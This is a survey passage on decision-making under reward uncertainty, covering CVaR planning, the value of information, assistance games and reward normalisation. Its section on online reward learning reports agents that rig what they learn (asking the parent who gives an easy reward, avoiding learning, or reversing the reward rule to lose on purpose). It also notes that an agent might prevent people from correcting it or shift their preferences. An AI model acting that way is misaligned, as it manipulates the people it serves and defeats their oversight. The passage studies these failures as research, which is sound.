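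$$\text{CVaR of B} = \frac{0.2\times(-12) + (q-0.2)\times 10}{q} = 10 - \frac{4.4}{q}.$$

This is greater than 5 only when $q$ is above 0.88, so the robot crosses the unfamiliar ground only if it averages over more than the worst 88% of its belief. At exactly 88%, the two routes are tied. Randomising between them does not help, because the CVaR of a mixture is linear in the probability of taking B, so always taking one of the routes is optimal.

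CVaR doesn't solve the problem of the reference point. If we subtract 20 from both payoffs under $r_1$, a robot that averages over the worst 5% values A at −15 and B at −12, so it crosses.

### A linear program for the mean and CVaR

Brown and colleagues called their method Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL). It chooses the policy that maximises a weighted sum,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r[\rho(\pi,r)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\rho(\pi,r)].$$

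At $\lambda = 1$ the agent plans for the mean reward, and at $\lambda = 0$ it considers only the worst fraction of the belief.

Computing CVaR directly would require sorting the returns, and the order changes with the policy. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev avoids this by introducing a threshold $\sigma$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\ \Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - X)\big]\Big).$$

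Raising $\sigma$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also increases the shortfall for every outcome below $\sigma$, which subtracts the amount multiplied by $P(X<\sigma)/(1-\alpha)$. The two effects balance when $P(X<\sigma)$ reaches $1-\alpha$. Subtracting the average shortfall in the worst $1-\alpha$ of outcomes from $\sigma$ then gives the average return in those outcomes.

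For example, for B and the worst half of the belief, with $\sigma = 10$, the shortfall is 0 under $r_1$ and 22 under $r_2$, so its mean is 4.4. The formula gives $10 - 4.4/0.5 = 1.2$, the same as the direct calculation.

For a finite list of reward functions, give each one a variable $z_i$ for its shortfall. The whole problem then becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\quad & \lambda\, u^\top \bar r + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i P(r_i)\, z_i\Big) \\
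\text{subject to}\quad & z_i \ge \sigma - u^\top r_i,\quad z_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i, \\
& u \text{ an occupancy measure}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The objective penalises the shortfalls, so each $z_i$ takes the lowest value the constraints allow, which is $\max(0,\ \sigma - u^\top r_i)$. The objective and constraints are linear in $u$, $\sigma$ and $z$, so this is a linear program. (The paper's appendix has a plus sign before the sum of shortfalls, which would make the maximum infinite. The main text has the correct sign.) Given the list of reward functions, Brown and colleagues solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop.

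They also offered a version that subtracts the demonstrator's return from the policy's return under each reward function. They called it "baseline regret", although it compares the policy with a demonstrator rather than the best possible policy. The subtraction cancels any constant added to a reward function, which is also the purpose of comparing with the training features in Lavaland.

### What changed as caution increased

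The first experiment was a version of the machine-replacement problem with four stages of wear and unknown costs. Leaving old parts in place is cheap on average, but it has a small chance of being very expensive, and that risk grows as the machine ages. The discount factor was 0.95. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so CVaR was the average over the worst 20 of them.

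At $\lambda = 1$ the policy never replaced parts. As $\lambda$ fell, it began to replace them some of the time. At $\lambda = 0$ it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Mixing the two actions probably helps because both costs are uncertain, and a policy that uses both is less exposed to either cost. The cautious policies had slightly lower expected return but did much better in the worst 1% of cases.

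In the second experiment, an agent had to reach the exit of a small grid of white and red squares whose rewards it did not know. One demonstration stayed on white squares but did not cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest route to the exit crossed red. The agent sampled 2,000 reward functions from its belief distribution and averaged over the worst 5%.

At $\lambda = 1$ the agent took a shortcut through the red squares. The version that compares with the demonstrator avoided red completely at $\lambda = 0$ and became more willing to cross it as $\lambda$ rose. The version based on return alone still crossed a red square at $\lambda = 0$, because white squares might also carry large penalties and a long detour over them would then greatly reduce the return. The choice of reference point therefore determined whether the most cautious agent avoided the unfamiliar squares.

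Both versions did better across the belief than two older methods. One of these, which used maximin, avoided red but behaved so randomly that it often took a long time to leave. Brown and colleagues scored each policy on the mean and CVaR that their own method optimises, rather than against a separate true reward function, which makes the comparison less informative. The experiments also did not test how the method would perform if the belief itself was wrong, a question one conference reviewer raised.

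### Larger tasks

The linear program needs a finite set of states and known transitions. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements in 2021 with a policy-gradient method, which runs the current policy, measures how well it does and adjusts it slightly to improve the objective. The agent scores the same trial runs under every candidate reward function, so it doesn't need extra experience of the environment.

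Each reward function's weight in the adjustment is normally its probability times $\lambda$. If the current policy's return under that function is among the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction, the multiplier rises from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the multiplier is 10.5 for reward functions in the worst 5% and 0.5 for the rest. The agent therefore works mainly on the reward functions under which it currently does badly.

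In one test, a simulated robot could take a shortcut through a region that was worth 5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. With a high $\lambda$ it went straight through, and with a low $\lambda$ it went almost entirely around. Training became unstable near $\lambda = 0$, and the policy trained at $\lambda = 0$ had a worse expected return and CVaR than the one trained at $\lambda = 0.2$. Javed and colleagues suggested that the instability arose because a reward function abruptly gains or loses extra weight when it enters or leaves the worst fraction.

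They then tested agents that had to infer the reward function from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In a rubbish-collecting task, the cautious agent collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in a forbidden grey area. An agent trained on the mean reward collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there.

The choice of rule probably doesn't explain this large difference. The mean reward gave about equal weight to collecting rubbish and staying in the permitted white area, and it penalised the grey area. The cautious policy did better on all three, so it would also have earned more under the mean reward. The agent trained on the mean reward had therefore not found the best policy for that reward. The cautious objective may have been easier to train on, because many of the possible reward functions gave no reward for just staying in the white area.

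A test with a robot arm gives clearer evidence about the rule itself. None of the demonstrations entered a certain region, so the belief about its value ranged from very bad to very good. The mean was positive, and the agent trained on the mean spent an average of 13.5 steps per episode there. The cautious agent spent 1.7 steps in the region and slightly more time at the target (102.0 steps against 94.5). In the video game Boxing, the cautious agent scored 23.9, while no other method scored above 2. For Boxing and the rubbish task, Javed and colleagues reported the value of $\lambda$ that worked best. A user who does not know the true reward function would have no direct way to find that value.

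### Caution with accurate and inaccurate beliefs

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) compares planning for the mean with planning for CVaR under three beliefs inferred from the same demonstrations. One comes from a slow but nearly exact sampling method, one from the paper's own faster approximation, and one from an older, badly overconfident approximation whose 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time.

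The test used 100 random grids, each with five short demonstrations. CVaR was the average over the worst 10% of the belief. Scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy earns 0 under the true reward function and the best policy earns 100. The last two columns show every policy's score under the near-exact belief.

| Belief used for planning | Rule | Return under the true reward | Expected return | Average over the worst 10% |
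|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Near-exact | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Faster approximation | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Faster approximation | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Overconfident | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| Overconfident | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With a near-exact belief, caution barely changed the true return and changed the worst cases only slightly. With the faster approximation, caution lowered the expected return by 16.8 and improved the worst cases by 0.7. But with the overconfident belief, planning for the mean did worse than acting at random, and planning for CVaR did much better.

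The last result partly answers the reviewer's question, since CVaR helped most when the belief was least accurate. But CVaR can't correct every mistake in the belief. If the robot in the shortcut example gave $r_2$ a probability of zero, it would value B at 10 at every level of caution.

### Unfamiliar things that are good

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to caution, which is that a robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about will avoid both lava and "a giant pot of gold". In the shortcut example, suppose the ground is worth 1,000 under $r_1$ instead of 10. A robot averaging over the worst 5% still values B at −12 and takes the road, although B is now worth 797.6 on average.

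Giving some weight to the mean helps with such extreme cases. With a payoff of 1,000, the robot crosses once $\lambda$ is above about 0.02, compared with about 0.97 for the original payoff of 10. A robot using the weighted sum can therefore distinguish a small possible gain from a very large one, if its belief includes the large one.

Researchers have also tried subtracting a variance penalty from the mean. (*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a similar penalty for training language models on human feedback.) Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared variance penalties with the lowest-reward-per-state planner on small grids. A light variance penalty lost the least return and gave the least uncertain results. With a penalty 100 times as large, or with the worst of 100 samples, the robot tended to stay near its starting point, a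 problem Liampas called "blindness to success".

Liampas also warned that an agent with a very large variance penalty might choose something harmful just because its effect was certain. Even a penalty equal to the variance can be enough when the payoffs are large. The variance of B in the shortcut example is 77.4, so its score is $5.6 - 77.4 = -71.8$. A robot choosing between B and a route certain to be worth −50 would take the certain route, although B is never worth less than −12. CVaR can't cause this mistake, because it never values a policy below its worst possible return.

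Another solution is to ask the designer what the unfamiliar thing is worth, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be essential. In Liampas's experiments, the robot showed several reward functions to a simulated person, who picked the one that worked best in each of several environments. While the robot was still unsure which reward function was correct, the cautious planner earned much less reward than a planner that used the mean. Most of that gap disappeared once the answers had almost settled the question.

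## What is lost by ignoring rewards seen during execution, 2020 to 2026

A robot can learn the reward for crossing unfamiliar ground by asking the designer or by crossing it. What it learns by crossing is useful only if it has more trips to make and its policy can change in response.

### The shortcut example over many trips

Suppose the robot makes the trip $T$ times and sees each payoff, and the correct reward function stays the same throughout. A robot committed to B earns $5.6T$ on average, and by the mean-reward theorem no other committed policy earns more. An adaptive robot takes B on the first trip. If B pays 10, the robot keeps crossing, and if B pays −12, it uses the road from then on. Each later trip is therefore worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$, and the expected total is

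$$5.6 + 9(T-1) = 9T - 3.4.$$

A robot that knew the reward function from the start would earn $9T$ over $T$ trips. Over ten trips, the committed robot earns 56, the adaptive robot earns 86.6, and the robot that knew the reward function earns 90. Without that knowledge, the committed robot loses 3.4 on every trip, while the adaptive robot loses 3.4 only once.

If the probability of $r_1$ drops to 0.7, the mean reward of B falls to 3.4, so a robot planning for the mean takes the road. The road pays 5 under both reward functions, so taking it never changes the robot's belief, and the robot keeps choosing the road even if it plans again after each trip. If it tries B first, it earns 3.4 on average on the first trip and $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 5 = 8.5$ on the second.

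| Expected total over two trips | $r_1$ has probability 0.8 | $r_1$ has probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best committed policy | 11.2 | 10 |
| Try B, then adapt | 14.6 | 11.9 |
| Reward function known from the start | 18 | 17 |

An experiment is easier to justify when more trips remain to benefit from it. Over $T$ trips, trying B first is better than always taking the road if the probability of $r_1$ is above $17/(17+5T)$. This threshold is about 0.77 for one trip, 0.63 for two and 0.25 for ten.

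### The value of information

The value of perfect information is what an agent would gain, on average, by learning the correct reward function before it acts:

$$\mathbb{E}_r[\rho^*(r)] - \max_\pi \rho(\pi,\bar r).$$

This is the minimum expected regret. For a single trip, it is 3.4 with the original probabilities and $8.5 - 5 = 3.5$ when $r_1$ has probability 0.7.

An agent that has to gather its own evidence gains less. Its gain is the best adaptive return minus the best committed return. With the original probabilities, this gain is $3.4(T-1)$. With the lower probability and two trips, it is $11.9 - 10 = 1.9$, because trying B lowers the return by 1.6 on the first trip and raises it by 3.5 on the second. The gain can't be negative if the belief is correct and the agent can find the best adaptive policy, since an adaptive agent can ignore what it sees. But approximate adaptive planners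 can do worse than a committed policy, as Su and Petrik found.

Free evidence has no value exactly when one policy remains optimal after every observation the agent might make. If B's reward under $r_2$ were 6 instead of −12, crossing would be best under both reward functions, so seeing the rewards would not change the robot's choice. Evidence also has no value when it comes too late to affect a choice. Suppose a bad crossing destroys the robot. A robot that survives should keep crossing, and a destroyed robot has no choices left, so committing to B gets as much reward as any adaptive policy.

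### Reward functions that change between episodes

The repeated trip is a small example of a reward-mixing MDP. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) defines this as an MDP in which one of $M$ reward functions is chosen at random at the start of each episode. The agent doesn't know which one, and the transitions are the same under all of them. One application is a website whose visitors have different tastes, where each visit is an episode.

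The best policy depends on the rewards seen earlier in the episode, and it cannot be found from the mean reward alone. Suppose an agent presses button X, then chooses between buttons Y and Z. There are two equally likely reward functions, and Z gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 under either. In one version of the problem, X and Y both give 1 under the first function and 0 under the second. In the other version, X gives 1 only under the first function and Y only under the second. The mean rewards are the same in both versions, but after X gives 1, the agent should press Y in the first version and Z in the second. In both versions, the second press gives an average reward of 0.8 if the agent uses the reward from X to choose, and at most 0.6 if it chooses in advance.

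An agent that doesn't know the reward functions in advance therefore has to learn which rewards tend to occur together. Kwon and colleagues showed how to do this for two equally likely functions and payoffs of 0 or 1. If action $x$ pays 1 with probability $p_1(x)$ under the first function and $p_2(x)$ under the second, the covariance between the payoffs of $x$ and $y$ is

$$\tfrac14\,\big(p_1(x)-p_2(x)\big)\big(p_1(y)-p_2(y)\big).$$

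The covariance for X and Y is +1/4 in the first version and −1/4 in the second. Together, the covariances and the average payoffs determine both reward functions, but the agent usually can't measure them all, because some pairs of states may be impossible to reach in the same episode. However, no policy can use the correlation between two such states, and Kwon and colleagues proved that the agent can find a nearly optimal policy without it.

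The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows as $S^2A^2$ times a polynomial in the episode length and $1/\varepsilon$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed loss of return. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid the factor $S^2A^2$.

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, extended the result to any number $M$ of reward functions. The exponent on $SA$ in their guarantee is $2M-1$, or the episode length $H$ if that is smaller. With 10 states, 5 actions, 5 reward functions and long episodes, $(SA)^9$ is about $2 \times 10^{15}$. They also proved that in the worst case the exponent must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. If each reward function gives fixed payoffs instead of random ones, the exponent grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

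These guarantees apply to an agent that has to learn the possible reward functions from experience. The robot in the shortcut example already knows those functions and their probabilities, so it needs no practice episodes. The guarantees also cover the number of episodes but not all of the computation, because the algorithm still has to plan for a partially observed problem after it has estimated the reward functions.

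### When someone reveals the reward later

Sometimes an agent has to start work before anyone tells it exactly what they want. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models this as a delayed-specification game. A person knows the true reward function and reveals it at a time $t$. The agent knows $t$ or its probability distribution, but it cannot learn about the reward earlier or affect when the person reveals it. One of its examples is a driver without a passenger, who does well to wait near many likely customers.

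After the reveal, the agent should follow an optimal policy for the true reward function, so the only open question is what to do beforehand. Let the reward depend on the state, and let $V^*_r(s)$ be the best return available from state $s$ under reward function $r$. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ until time $t$ has the expected return

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathbb{E}_r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i r(s_i) + \gamma^t V^*_r(s_t)\Big] \\
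&\quad= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i \bar r(s_i)\Big] + \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\bar V(s_t)\big],
\qquad \bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}_r[V^*_r(s)].
\end{aligned}
$$

The agent's path before the reveal can't depend on which reward function is correct, so the first term depends on the reward functions only through their mean, as in the mean-reward theorem, and the second only through $\bar V$. $\bar V(s)$ averages the best returns under each reward function, rather than giving the best return under the mean reward, so it is high in states from which the agent can do well whichever reward function turns out to be correct. Good early behaviour therefore balances the mean reward against keeping many possible goals reachable.

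In the shortcut example, suppose the robot's owner will tell it the correct reward function in an hour and the robot can't turn back once it has chosen a route. Setting out across the ground is worth 5.6. Waiting at the fork is worth 9 minus the reward lost by the delay, so the robot should wait if the delay loses less than 3.4, the value of perfect information.

If the reveal is far off, discounting makes the second term small, and the agent should plan mainly for the mean reward. Only the mean reward matters if $\bar V$ is the same in every state, and only the goals within reach matter if the mean reward is the same everywhere.

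When the person has a fixed probability $p$ of revealing the reward at each step, the early problem becomes an ordinary MDP with the reward

$$r'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar r(s) + p\,\bar V(s)$$

and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. For a finite list of reward functions, the agent solves one MDP per function to calculate $\bar V$ and then one more to choose its early actions. This is far cheaper than adaptive planning in general, because the agent either knows nothing new or knows everything.

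Turner and colleagues used the expected return in this game to score an existing method for avoiding side effects, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue 20 randomly generated goals. They compared the penalised agent with one that only maximised the stated reward, on two small grids where the reveal came at step 10. In one grid, the direct route to the goal pushed a box irreversibly into a corner. The penalised agent scored higher on this grid for 780 of 1,000 random reward functions, with an average advantage of 15.59. In the other grid, where the agent could bump into a moving person, it scored higher for only 493, with an average advantage of 1.22.

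Another experiment used a reward function that penalised the side effect, and then the same function with its sign reversed. The penalised agent scored 472 and 495 higher on the two grids under the first function, and 2 and 20 lower under the second. Keeping options open therefore lowered the score only slightly even when the side effect was desirable. The penalty was not derived from the game, so these results don't measure how close the agent came to the best possible early behaviour.

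### Learning the reward and acting on it together

Many systems separate reward learning from control by first inferring a reward function from human feedback and then finding a policy for it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares this with assistance, where one policy both learns what the person wants and acts on it. In assistance, the person is part of the agent's environment, and the correct reward function is a hidden part of the state.

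In one example from Shah and colleagues, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and can't yet say which filling she wants. A robot that must finish learning before it acts cannot begin. An assistive robot makes the crust, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling later. It also asks only about things that affect what it will do, so it asks how to throw away spoiled ingredients only if some have spoiled. Shah and colleagues describe reward learning as the special case of assistance in which all communication comes before any action. An assistive agent that solves its problem exactly therefore does at least as well as a reward-learning agent.

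An article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, warns of a related problem, which is that an agent that infers possible reward functions and then maximises a weighted sum of them can do badly when it has to learn and act at the same time. The robot that stays on the road forever when $r_1$ has probability 0.7 is a simple case. It updates its belief correctly whenever evidence arrives, but it doesn't count the value of evidence when it chooses a route.

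Assistance has mostly been limited to small problems because the planning is hard. For a fixed model of the person, Shah and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving a partially observed MDP. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 goals. A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, but the assistant has to infer what is correct from the person's actions.

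The first assistants, trained with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) alongside a simulated person, were almost useless. Most of their early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so they learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the house the person wants and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

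| Assistant | Share of the house completed by both | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained assistant did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and used the network alone, so extra computation during the game doesn't explain its advantage.

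In a further test, real people built the same house alone and with different assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other misplaced ones, the kind of adaptation that a committed policy rules out.

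These results show that useful adaptive policies are possible even with an enormous number of reward functions. They don't measure the value of adapting, because none of the comparisons included the best committed policy. The distinction between adaptive and committed policies is also less clear in this game, since the blocks the person has placed are both part of the state and evidence about the plan, so even an assistant without memory can respond to them.

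### Guarantees for repeated assistance

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves how well an assistant and a person can do over $T$ rounds. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see. The person acts, the assistant sees that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The preference may change between rounds, but not in response to earlier rounds. The assistant sees the reward it received, but not what its other actions would have earned.

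Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the total reward that the person and assistant earn together with that of the best two fixed policies, one that maps preferences to the person's actions and one that maps those actions to the assistant's responses. Their algorithms run in polynomial time and guarantee at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best policies' total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. If the person and assistant agree beforehand on how sequences of the person's actions correspond to the assistant's policies, the shortfall grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$.

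No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with a comparable shortfall unless RP = NP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem had a fast randomised algorithm. The difficulty comes from the many ways the person's actions could signal preferences. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do.

### Reactions instead of rewards

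In practice, an agent often sees how people react but not the true reward. Suppose the robot crosses the ground once and its owner frowns or smiles. The owner frowns with probability 0.9 if $r_2$ is correct and 0.1 if $r_1$ is correct. After a frown, the probability of $r_2$ is about 0.69, so the robot should take the road on its second trip, while after a smile it should cross the ground again. The second trip is then worth 8.26 on average, compared with 9 if the robot had seen the payoff and 5.6 if it had learned nothing.

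If the reaction were right only 54% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the robot should cross again even after a frown. More reactions would help if their errors were independent. But if the owner had misjudged the ground, every reaction would repeat that mistake, and the robot would learn nothing from frowns after the first.

People may also learn what they want as they go. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps a person choose repeatedly among several options with unknown average payoffs. The person sees the payoffs and learns from them, while the robot sees only which options the person picks. With a correct model of how the person learns, the robot lowered the regret of most simulated learners. But when the robot assumed that the person already knew the best option and only made occasional mistakes, the person could do worse than with no help.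 Because an early choice may be an experiment, the paper treats the person's way of learning as part of what the robot has to model.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran into a similar problem when simulating people. A model of nearly optimal play finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A model that combined imitation of real players with planning finished 26%, and they used this model to train the assistant they tested with people.

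### Exploring without seeing any rewards

An agent can benefit from adapting even if it gets no evidence about the reward, as long as it learns something else. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from an expert who knows more than they do. In the main example, one door leads to gold worth 10 and the other to a tiger worth −100. The expert knows which is which and goes to the gold. An agent that copies the expert without knowing this picks a door at random and averages −45, ignoring discounting. If it could listen at the doors for a penalty of 1, and its hearing were perfect, it would earn 9. But the expert never listens, so the demonstrations don't show that listening is useful or how large the penalty is.

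The method infers a belief about the rewards from the demonstrations, and the designer adds a prior for the reward of exploratory actions such as listening. The agent then plans with the mean of these rewards. While running, it adapts only to the transitions, by updating its belief about which door hides the tiger. It never sees a reward, and the rewards of gold and tiger don't depend on the doors, so its belief about the rewards stays the same and averaging them loses nothing.

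The agent's behaviour depended heavily on the prior for listening. When listening was worth nearly as much as finding the gold, the agent listened for a long time and usually chose the right door. When the two were worth the same, it kept listening and never opened a door. When listening was worth less, the agent listened less and found the gold less often. In a larger grid that the agent saw as an image, a moderate prior led to about the same behaviour as a hand-written reward function. Without the prior, the agent chose its first door at random.

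The designer therefore has to supply what the demonstrations leave out, including which states are safe to explore. Vuorio and colleagues also gave the agent the exact rule for updating its belief about the doors. In a real application, the agent would have to learn this rule.

### Can an agent influence what it learns?

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) object in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that an agent learning its reward function while acting may steer the learning towards rewards that are easy to earn. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to follow and adopts the answer. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the child knows the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask.

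Such an agent may accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is correct. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the reward of 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. They proved that an agent maximising the value of an unriggable process never accepts this kind of certain loss.

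An agent may also avoid learning its reward function. In a version on a small grid, both parents would answer "doctor" if asked, and the agent could predict this. But until it asked, its official reward function was an equal mixture of the doctor and banker reward functions. It therefore avoided both parents and went for the banker's money, which was worth 4.9 under the mixture and −0.1 under the doctor reward function.

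An agent can still manipulate the process even if it can't change the average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer uninfluenceable processes, where the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can't change.

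An agent that treats the reward function as a fixed unknown and updates with Bayes' rule meets this condition. If the robot crosses the ground, its probability for $r_2$ will go to 1 with probability 0.2 and to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.2. The average is also 0.2 for any other action or question. A parent's answer is then evidence about which career is right, but doesn't determine it. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar argument for assistance games, in which the assistant's score depends on the person's hidden goal, which deception doesn't change, and not on the person's approval.

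Another reply is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, the agent could be told to maximise the reward function that someone would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write down a reward function itself, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the person would have written. Armstrong and colleagues proved that this construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. On their grid, they defined the correct reward as the one the mother would state. When both parents were sure to say "doctor", the modified agent went straight to the doctor's reward and earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, it walked to the mother and earned 5.0 on average, while the unmodified agent asked the nearer father and earned 2.45. The modified agent was built around the mother's answer,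 so its better score under that standard is not surprising.

Both replies require the designer to settle a lot in advance. The Bayesian agent needs a correct account of how people's reactions depend on what they want, and the other agent needs a precise description of what would have happened without it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Turner and colleagues similarly warn that the delayed-specification game assumes the agent can't affect the reveal, whereas in a shared environment an agent might prevent people from correcting it.

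The replies also assume that the person's preferences exist independently of the agent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead models preferences that change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. It compares eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim for in this case. Each one either encourages undesirable influence on people or makes the system too averse to risk. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Committing to a policy removes the incentive to manipulate evidence, because the policy will never use it. But the policy can still change what people want, and planning for a fixed reward function provides no incentive to avoid this.

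## Rewards in different units and the choice of prior, 2021 to 2025

The mean reward adds up numbers from different reward functions, so it makes sense only if those numbers are in the same unit. Sums of money meet this condition, but reward functions inferred from behaviour often don't, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best under it.

In the shortcut example, doubling both payoffs under $r_2$ gives 10 for the road and −24 for the unfamiliar ground. An agent that knew $r_2$ was correct would still take the road. But the mean reward becomes $0.8\times5+0.2\times10=6$ for A and $0.8\times10+0.2\times(-24)=3.2$ for B, so the uncertain robot now takes the road too. Doubling $r_2$ has the same effect on the choice as doubling its odds, which would raise its probability from 0.2 to 1/3. Multiplying $r_2$ by any factor above about 1.18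 changes the decision.

Minimax regret also depends on the scale of each reward function, but not on constants added to it. If $r_2$ is doubled, a robot that is allowed to randomise takes B with probability 5/39 instead of 5/22.

### What behaviour reveals about scale

Skalse and Abate group reward functions that cannot be distinguished using a given kind of data. An agent that averages across several groups has to pick one reward function from each, and the result depends on its choices.

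An agent can infer the scale of the rewards from how often a fallible expert makes mistakes, but only if it knows the expert's reliability $\beta$, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same behaviour.

Another common model assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The size of the bonus then sets the scale, but much else remains open. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function behind a known policy $\pi$ of this kind. Leaving out its dependence on time, the formula is

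$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')],$$

where $\nu$ can be any function of the state.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that adding a constant to the reward for every step can also change the optimal policy in tasks that end on success or failure. An agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches an exit will hurry there. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the agent gains 1 per step and does better to stay away from the exit. Comparisons between equally long stretches of behaviour give the same answers under both reward functions.

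### Normalising each reward function

One remedy is to put every reward function on a standard scale before averaging. Range normalisation divides each one by the gap between its best and worst achievable returns:

$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_\pi \rho(\pi,r_i) - \min_\pi \rho(\pi,r_i)}.$$

Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation across the options instead. For a single choice among $k$ actions with average reward $\mu_i$, this is

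$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac1k\sum_a \big(r_i(a)-\mu_i\big)^2}.$$

In the shortcut example, the ranges are 5 and 17, and the standard deviations are 2.5 and 8.5. After either kind of normalisation, $r_1$ favours B by as much as $r_2$ favours A, so the robot takes B because $r_1$ is more probable. Doubling $r_2$ no longer affects the choice, but normalisation also removes all other information about the size of the payoffs. With only two options, both methods reduce to planning for the more probable reward function.

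### Voting between reward functions

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020; conference version 2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is correct. Each theory has its own reward function and a probability. They doubted that theories as different as utilitarianism, which judges acts by total well-being, and deontology, which judges them by rules, have a common unit. They therefore wanted a theory's influence to depend only on its probability.

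Their experiments use small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent intervenes. The utilitarian reward function counts everyone harmed, while the deontological one counts only harm that the agent causes.

| Dilemma | Option | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Flip a switch, harming 1 person | −1 | −1 |
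| Classic | Do nothing | $-X$ | 0 |
| Double | Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Flip a switch, harming 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | $-X$ | 0 |
| Doomsday | As in the classic dilemma, plus a "doomsday" action | −300 | −10 |

They first multiplied the deontological rewards in the classic dilemma by ten, which confirmed that the mean reward depends on scale. With $X=5$ and the original rewards, an agent maximizing the mean reward should flip the switch when the probability of utilitarianism is above 0.2. The multiplication raises this threshold to about 0.71.

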